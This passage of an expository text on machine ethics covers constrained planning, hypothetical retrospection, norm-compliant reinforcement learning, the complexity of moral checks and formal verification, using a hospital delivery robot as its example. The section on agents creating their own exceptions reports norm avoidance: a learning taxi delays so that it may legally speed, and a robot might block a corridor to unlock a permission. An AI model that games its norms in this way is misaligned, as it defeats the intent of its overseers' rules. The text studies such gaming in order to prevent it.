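| Limit the expected number of collisions over a whole day to 0.01 | The robot may make ten drives | An eleventh delivery is impermissible however urgent it is, so each delivery's status depends on the others |
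| Add up the penalties for all neglected duties and limit the total | The robot may drive while the total stays low | Duties have exchange rates, so greater care with one duty makes room for more risk on another |
| Set a separate limit for each norm | No norm can use up another's allowance | The limits may conflict, and somebody has to justify each one |

The last remedy is common in safe reinforcement learning. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in agents that make sequences of decisions, describes the standard model, a constrained Markov decision process. The model adds cost functions to the reward function, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the cost constraints.

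All four remedies need a number that the original rule didn't contain. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) warn that letting the limit on risk rise with the benefits of the act, so that a robot may take greater risks for a more urgent delivery, could soon turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. A fixed limit avoids that, but then the robot may take no more risk to deliver a heart drug than to deliver a magazine. The second problem seems worse for a hospital, which probably has to accept some weighing of risks against benefits and should state openly how it does so.

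### Other people's prospects

None of the three constraints refers directly to how the people around the robot fare. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add a model of each member of the "moral community", the set of agents whose interests count. The model estimates how well off member i can expect to be now, Vᵢ(s), and after the system takes action a, Vᵢ(s, a). They use it in three new constraints, each with a tolerance τ:

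- Golden Rule: Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s, π(s)) ≤ τ for every state s and member i, so no action may make anyone's prospects worse by more than τ.
- Act utilitarianism: in every state, the members' total prospects after π(s) are within τ of the highest total that any action offers.
- Veil of ignorance, after John Rawls: |Vπ(s) − Vᵢ(sᵢ)| ≤ τ whenever the system's state s and the member's state sᵢ differ only in facts behind the veil, such as who has the right of way.

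The third constraint captures only part of Rawls's idea. He asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position, whereas the constraint requires people in different positions to be about equally well off.

Nashed and colleagues tested the constraints on cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with the right of way can continue or let another car in, and each car loses a point for every time step it waits. Under act utilitarianism, the car with the right of way always gave way with a tolerance below 1.8, sometimes gave way between 1.8 and 3.8, and never did above that. Under the Golden Rule, it sometimes gave way with a tolerance below 0.48. The veil of ignorance allowed no policy until the tolerance reached a threshold between 1.5 and 1.78, depending on which facts were veiled.

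In one version, some states carried an extra risk of causing an accident. With a tolerance below 0.5, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule, because in at least one state every action put somebody at too much risk. Act utilitarianism can never rule out every policy, because some action always has the highest total. Nashed and colleagues count the Golden Rule's failure as an advantage, since it gives developers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. That is sensible at the design stage, but a robot already in the corridor needs some policy, even if only a safe way of stopping.

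The constraints also depend on knowing how the agent's actions affect others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced that part of the model with uniform guesses, the car continued every time under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, whatever the tolerance. It could no longer predict the effect of giving way, so the constraints gave it no reason to do so.

### Judging a choice from each of its outcomes

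A robot can compare the risks of its options instead of setting a limit on risk. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues adapted hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. The toss is the better choice because a person who loses it and gets nothing can still defend having taken a good chance of something far better than an apple, while a person who took the apple cannot defend missing that chance.

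The program imagines every outcome of every action and asks two questions about each pair of outcomes that belong to different actions:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely than the other to violate that principle?

If both answers are yes, the outcome is open to a justified complaint, which Hansson calls negative retrospection. The program chooses the action least likely to end in such an outcome. The second question is included so that people who took a reasonable risk and were unlucky are not open to this complaint.

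Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system knows from other students' loans which book is useful. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student reads it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 30% to 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out their data was used.

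If passing is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the program recommends the book. It still does if discovery is worth −1, since the expected values are 0.49 for recommending and 0.3 for staying silent. If discovery is worth −5, the expected value of recommending falls to 0.29 and the program stays silent. Kolker and colleagues then made passing the only value again but added a rule against misusing data. Every outcome of recommending breaks this rule and is therefore open to complaint. Staying silent is open to complaint only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the program stays silent.

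This procedure would let the hospital robot drive. Suppose its only norms are to avoid collisions and to deliver the medicine, and a collision prevents the delivery. Driving leads to a justified complaint with a probability of 0.001, and staying put is certain to lead to one. But the comparison leaves out how serious each violation is. Even if the risk of a collision were 90%, the robot would still drive, because 0.9 is less than 1. To prevent that, the designer could give the two norms utilities, but would then have to decide how many missed deliveries are as bad as one collision.

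### Planning under several moral theories

The 2023 program compares single actions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends it to policies. Its planner can consider several moral theories, each with its own way of scoring outcomes, and stakeholders can rank the theories or leave them equal. The planner first discards any policy that does worse than another on one score and no better on the rest. It then compares the remaining policies by hypothetical retrospection. A complaint against a policy fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers that policy.

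The test case is a dilemma that Jules Coleman discussed in 1992. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die before his next supply arrives. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house. In a simple version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours he must wait, so his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, although an absolute rule against theft forbids it.

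The experiments used a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal may be caught and can leave money for Carla. Non-acceptability is the probability of ending in an outcome open to complaint, counting each outcome once for every complaint against it.

| Theories and their ranking | Choice | Hal's expected value | Carla's expected value | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
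| Carla's welfare ranks first | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranks first | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Both rank equally with a ban on stealing | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation rank above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

Ranking the ban on stealing equally with the two people's welfare doesn't change the decision, but it raises the decision's non-acceptability, making it harder to defend. Kolker and colleagues attribute the lower non-acceptability in the last row to compensation, but that run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, which removes some complaints by itself.

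Ranking the theories brings back the problem of absolute rules. When Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal may not take even a tiny risk with her life to save his own. If the hospital ranked "no collisions" above "deliver the medicine", its robot would stay put because of a 1 in 1,000 risk of collision. If the two ranked equally, it would drive even at a 90% risk. The planner also needs a measure of how serious each violation is, which a ranking can't provide.

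This planner has an advantage over the method of Svegliato and colleagues: it always recommends a policy, because some policy always has the lowest non-acceptability. It also excludes policies that choose actions at random, because chance arguably has no place in ethical decisions, so it could never decide to lie in a random one out of ten deliveries.

The planner can also pursue ordinary goals within a budget. Kolker and colleagues describe an agent that manages a company's investments and, because each gift to charity is good, keeps giving until the company is bankrupt. Their planner limits the expected cost of the whole policy and lets the choice of action depend on the time as well as the state. The agent can then give for a while and stop when it needs the rest of the money for its goal.

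### Norms on learned policies

All these methods require the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't have them, and it may break norms while it learns. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) was an early attempt to control such agents. Its "restraining bolt" is a specification in temporal logic of which courses of events are desirable. The specification can refer to facts that the agent can't observe, such as the age of the person it is serving.

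Later work gives the agent a second score for compliance. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a "non-compliance function" alongside the ordinary reward, and the agent looks for the policy that is best for its task among those that comply best. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) instead improves a policy step by step while it satisfies a formula of deontic logic. The paper proves that this process reaches a local maximum, a policy that no small permitted change would improve, though a very different policy might be better.

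In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a duty to bring something about restricts the agent more than a prohibition does. The agent learns a separate policy for each such duty and fulfills the duty by taking the one action that policy selects in each state. Under a prohibition, the agent may follow any course of action as long as it remains "sufficiently unlikely" to break the prohibition, so the definition of compliance includes a tolerance for risk.

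Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds a way to decide which norms apply. A separate module represents each party with a stake in the agent's conduct, such as a taxi company or the police, and the modules exchange arguments about exceptions. For instance, a taxi may stop on the road to pick up a passenger unless there is a parking space nearby. If the agent breaks a norm that applies, it receives a violation score of −1.

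For each action in each state, the agent learns two estimates, one of future reward and one of future violations. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one example, a taxi can stop on the road for its passenger, which earns a reward of 100 but commits one violation, or drive to a parking space. Driving there at 70 km/h earns 80 with one violation, while driving at 50 km/h earns 60 and at 30 km/h earns 40, both with none. The taxi chooses 50 km/h because it earns the most of the two options without violations.

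Alcaraz also tested a tolerant version, which keeps every action whose violation estimate is within a margin δ of the best. The margin allows small risks and compensates for imperfect learning. Two equally lawful actions may have estimates of −0.001 and −0.002, and a strict agent would discard the second because of this error, even if it was much better for the task. But the agent applies the margin separately at every step, so small risks could add up, as they do with a cut-off for each drive.

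The tests used a ten-by-ten grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the agent had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 points, out of a maximum of 79 without a violation. It also adapted when a simulated human sometimes cancelled the exception to the speed limit. On another map, the tolerant agent took a short cut across the pavement, accepting one violation for a higher reward, while the strict agent did not take the short cut.

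### Agents that create their own exceptions

In one version of the test, the taxi received no penalty for waiting without a passenger. The norms allowed a taxi to speed in the evening if it was running late with a passenger on board, so the agent waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast, without breaking any norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. Similarly, a hospital robot that may cross a patient's room only if the corridor is blocked could learn to block the corridor with a trolley.

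Checking only for violations would miss this, so the agent also has to track how the exception arose. Under Alcaraz's definition, an agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. If the agent disabled a norm itself, it treats ignoring that norm as nearly as bad as violating it. The most refined version makes an allowance if the agent disabled the norm while lawfully pursuing another goal. For example, a tram may wait at a busy stop to pick up more passengers, but not just to become late enough to be allowed to speed.

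Alcaraz compared the versions on six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. The simplest remedy succeeded in four, a version that also looked for fully compliant routes to the goal in five, and the most refined version in all six. Alcaraz devised both the cases and the correct answers, and acknowledges that one answer is open to dispute. Every action in the six cases also has a single certain result. With uncertain outcomes, almost any action could make an exception slightly more or less likely. Under the definition, an agent would be responsible for even the smallest avoidable increase, so the definition would probably need a tolerance too.

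## How much computation does each test take, and can compliance be proved?

Alcaraz could work out the right answers to six small test cases by hand, but a hospital robot will face far more situations than anyone can test in advance. It has to judge its plans while a patient waits, so its norms are of little use if the planner can't apply them in time. The hospital will also want some assurance that the robot will follow its norms in situations nobody has tested.

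### Four complexity classes

Computer scientists classify a problem by how fast the worst-case work of solving it grows with the size of the input. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains this with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient that tastes good by itself needs to consider each one only once. But some good ingredients taste terrible together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, more than a billion. Considering one per second would take about 34 years, and each additional ingredient would double that time.

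Four classes are enough to describe most of the tests on plans:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n². Computer scientists usually call these problems tractable.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. It is easy to check that a particular salad tastes good enough, for instance, even if finding it was hard.
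- co-NP contains the problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "no" in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the other three classes.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve a problem that is complete for NP, co-NP or PSPACE.

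### Judging a single plan

Lindner and colleagues proved how hard it is to check a given plan against each of their principles.

| Principle | Class | What the planner may have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | P | Each action in the plan, once |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | Every version of the plan with some actions skipped |
| No instrumental harm | co-NP-complete | Every version with a harmful effect deleted from some actions |
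| Double effect | co-NP-complete | The same versions, plus four quick checks |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Every reachable state |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Every plan that might avoid a harm |

Deleting actions from a plan with n actions gives 2ⁿ versions, counting the original. One harmful fact and one shortened version that avoids it are enough to show that the plan violates do-no-harm. A computer can check that evidence quickly, so deciding whether a plan satisfies do-no-harm is in co-NP.

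To prove that the problem is also complete, Lindner and colleagues start from an NP-complete logical puzzle. The goal is to make each variable true or false so that every statement in a list holds, where each statement has a form like "x or y or not z". They turn the puzzle into a plan whose first actions each make one variable true. Skipping one of these actions leaves its variable false, so each way of skipping them is one attempt at the puzzle. Later actions check the statements and remove a harm if all of them hold. A last action restores the harm, but the planner can skip that too. The plan is therefore impermissible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The printed proof has "co-NP-hard" where it should have "NP-hard", and one action produces the harm where it should remove it, but these errors don't affect the result.

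The proof for the utilitarian principle takes any planning problem and adds two bonus facts worth 1 each, with everything else worth 0. One new action obtains the first bonus at any time. Another obtains the second, but only once the original goal holds. A plan that collects only the first bonus has a total of 1, so it is permissible only if the original goal is unreachable, since reaching that goal would allow a total of 2. Judging this one-step plan is therefore as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution, which is PSPACE-complete. The proof for the Asimovian principle is similar. If the only harm is that the goal remains unachieved, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would achieve it.

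Some norms about outcomes take little computation to check. If a norm requires a total value of at least 8, the planner can test it by simulating the plan once and adding up the values. Do-no-harm also becomes quick to check under Krarup and colleagues' simpler definition, which considers only the actual effects of the plan's own actions. The utilitarian principle is hard to check because it compares the plan with everything else the robot could have done.

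Ranked values show the same contrast. Grandi and colleagues proved that comparing two given plans is in P, because the planner can simulate each plan, evaluate every temporal formula on it and compare the results in order of rank. Three other problems are PSPACE-complete: detecting that an agent's values conflict, confirming that a set of values is a minimal contraction, and determining whether a better plan exists within a given length. A robot can therefore explain quickly why plan D beats plan C, but in a large problem it may be unable to prove in time that no other plan beats plan D. Grandi and colleagues suggest looking for approximate methods or restricting the language to make the problem easier.

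### Cheap tests and costly knowledge

The deontological test takes the least computation of any in the table, but following deontology may still take a lot of work. According to Stenseke, an agent with a stored rule for every situation could act almost instantly if it recognised each situation correctly and the stored action was always right. Both conditions require a great deal of knowledge. The hospital robot can look up the act value of a false alarm in a moment because somebody has already decided that false alarms are lies and that lying is bad. Stenseke compares this with the law, which people can follow fairly easily because courts do the difficult interpretation.

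Deriving the rules by logic can also take a lot of computation. Standard Deontic Logic is a modal logic, and many modal logics have PSPACE-complete reasoning problems. For one deontic logic about what agents bring about, no program can decide in every case whether a formula is satisfiable. Stenseke also cites a tractable logic of obligation and permission, but it can express much less.

For virtue ethics, most of the cost lies in learning from examples. If a learner has to pick the right rule from a finite set H, a standard result gives the number of examples as

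n = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate that the designer will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated risk that learning fails. Suppose the hospital has a million candidate rules for which plans a good nurse would accept, and tolerates a 5% error rate and a 1% risk of failure. The robot then needs about 369 labelled plans, which is surprisingly few. But the formula assumes that one of the candidates is right and that new plans resemble the examples, and even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard.

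The consequentialist's problem is hard even for an agent that can immediately find out the value of any course of action. With four actions available, each usable once, there are 15 combinations to compare, or 64 if the order matters, and these numbers grow at least exponentially with the number of actions. Uncertainty makes the problem harder. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children left alone keep changing what they are doing. In the general form of this problem, even determining whether the best policy achieves anything is PSPACE-hard, which also rules out good approximations.

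Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That follows if "perfect" means finding the best answer to every problem of these kinds, however large. The result matters less for a robot choosing among five plans, and Stenseke accepts that intractability is not a great concern when the input is small. He also proposes that following a moral theory meant to guide action should require solving only problems that its followers can solve. Consequentialists who offer their theory as a criterion of rightness rather than a decision procedure could reply that it was never meant to guide action in this way.

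### Finding an admissible plan

A planner has to find a plan as well as judge it. Ordinary planning is already PSPACE-complete, so the search is still hard for a robot with only deontological norms, although it can discard forbidden actions as it searches. Under the do-no-harm principle, the robot may have to run a computationally demanding check on many candidate plans.

Benninger measured computation time in a student project at the University of Freiburg, using a version of the computer game Sokoban, in which a player pushes crates onto goal squares. In this version, the player can also kill a cat by moving onto its square, or cause a train crash by leaving a crate on the track. The table gives search times in seconds for four puzzles, with a limit of one hour.

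| Method | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no norm | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Full penalty for avoidable harms at every step | 0.429 | 0.767 | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 |
| Penalty that stops at the first avoidable harm | 0.015 | 0.679 | 0.254 | Over 3,600 |
| Rough penalty that counts all harms, avoidable or not | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.213 | 775 |
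| No penalty; check complete plans only | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.629 | 809 |

The ordinary planner was fastest because it killed the cat or crashed the train in every puzzle. In puzzles 3 and 4, its plan had five steps, while the permissible plan had 22.

Puzzle 4 is puzzle 3 plus a train crash that the player can't prevent. This raised the best time from a fifth of a second to 13 minutes. In puzzle 3, the permissible plan ends with no harm, so the planner can approve it immediately. In puzzle 4, the crash has happened by the end of every plan, and the planner has to confirm that it would also have happened in every shortened version. A 22-step plan has 2²², or 4,194,304, versions.

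Rejecting a bad plan is much quicker. The planner first simulates doing nothing, and if the cat survives, the plan fails at once. That is how the method in the last row could get through 5,619 candidates in puzzle 4. The difference matters in hospitals, where there is always some harm a delivery robot can't prevent, such as a patient's pain. The designer could save most of this work by excluding from the check any harm the robot can't affect.

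Benninger also proves that the search never returns an impermissible plan and finds a permissible one if it exists. But the proof can't guarantee that the description of the actions suits the principle, and the way the puzzles describe movement means the planner could still approve plans that break it. "Move right from square 1 to square 2" and "move right from square 2 to square 3" are separate actions. If the planner skips the first, the player is in the wrong place for the second, so the simulation skips that too. The planner may then miss a shortened version of the plan in which the player would have pushed the crate off the track. Replacing these actions with a general "move right" fixed this, but preparing even a tiny puzzle then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so Benninger ran the measurements with the original description.

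### Planners with external checkers

A designer can also separate the checks from the planner, so that lawyers or ethicists in each country can maintain their own. Hayashi, Mitsikas and Taheri (2023) treated legal norms as hard constraints and ethical norms as soft ones, to be satisfied as far as possible. In 2025, Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, moved the two kinds of norm into independent modules that can run on different servers. Their agent works as follows:

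1. The planner produces the cheapest plan it can find and sends it to the legal checker.
2. It repeats this with the next cheapest plan until it has a set number of legal plans or runs out of candidates.
3. The ethical checker picks the best of the legal plans.
4. The agent carries out the plan one action at a time, and replans if circumstances change.

In the paper's example, a company moves personal data through a network that includes computers outside the European Union. The legal checker tests each action separately against EU data protection rules, so it works like the deontological test. For instance, it rejects any plan that sends data out of the EU against the owner's wishes. The ethical checker ranks the remaining plans by six criteria in strict order of priority, starting with technical safety and the sensitivity of the data.

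Limiting the number of plans avoids searching through every alternative, but it may keep the best plan from reaching the ethical checker. Suppose the hospital robot's planner favors the quickest plans, the legal checker has no rule against lies or intrusions, and the limit is two plans. The ethical checker would then receive only plans B and C, and would have to choose one of them because it ranks plans without judging whether any is acceptable.

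Communication between the modules also takes time. In the basic version, the checkers query the planner whenever they need a fact, and the planner requests new checks after every action. In a second version, each checker keeps its own copy of the facts that its norms depend on, and the planner skips the checks after an action that changes none of them. Hayashi and colleagues report that this version needed fewer messages and less computation time in simulations. If the list of relevant facts is incomplete, however, the agent could continue with an outdated verdict. A third version avoids that risk by copying every fact.

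### Proving that an agent complies

Checkers test plans one at a time, while the agent is running. Formal verification is meant to prove in advance that a system meets its specification. One method, model checking, uses a model M of all the system's possible executions and checks whether a property φ holds in every one of them, written M ⊨ φ. Covering every execution takes a lot of computation. Evaluating a temporal formula on one finished plan is in P, but Stenseke reports that model checking is PSPACE-complete for several versions of temporal logic.

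Someone also has to choose φ. When people disagree about what is right, they can't use "the agent always does the right thing" as a specification. Dennis and Fisher therefore propose two kinds of property. The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least bad option according to that theory. The second is that the agent behaves properly in scenarios where the right answer is clear.

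They illustrate the first kind with a robot that can intercept a person walking towards danger. A "governor" program ranks the robot's options by Asimov's laws, which put protecting people first, obeying orders second and the robot's own survival third. For the proof, the researchers replaced the rest of the robot with an artificial environment that supplied every combination of comparisons between two or three options, where one option could be better than, worse than or as good as another under each law. They proved that if the governor chose an option that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. The proof takes the comparisons as given, so it would still hold if the robot had predicted the person's path wrongly, and it doesn't show that Asimov's laws are good.

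Their example of the second kind is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. It has up to four options: an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. Its policy treats harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, to itself and to property. There are 15 possible combinations with at least one option available, and the model checker can cover them all. The researchers confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

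The smart home that did not switch on its lights during a fire shows why both kinds of proof are necessary. Its program applied double effect exactly as written, so a proof of the first kind would have succeeded. Checking the scenario property that the home attempts an evacuation in every fire, day or night, would have exposed the fault. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a system is not necessarily correct just because the people affected have approved its values. The model looked simple, and they think many people would have approved it without noticing the consequence.

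For the hospital robot, a model checker could prove that the planner never selects a plan containing an act marked as a lie. The proof would not show that every lie is marked, so the robot might still play a recording of a doctor's voice to clear the corridor. Nor would it show that the action model is correct, and a model that omits the nurse's other patient makes plan D look harmless. If a sensor reports that a patient's room is an empty corridor, the robot can intrude on the patient while following a plan that satisfies every norm. Engineers can test sensors and compare the action model with what happens on the ward, but these checks provide evidence rather than proof.

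Verification before deployment also becomes outdated if the robot's norms change. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could store them as explicit rules and recheck itself against standard scenarios, reporting any preference that conflicts with those scenarios. A hospital could use this to detect a new ranking of values that stops the robot from calling for help in an emergency, but only if the scenarios include such an emergency.
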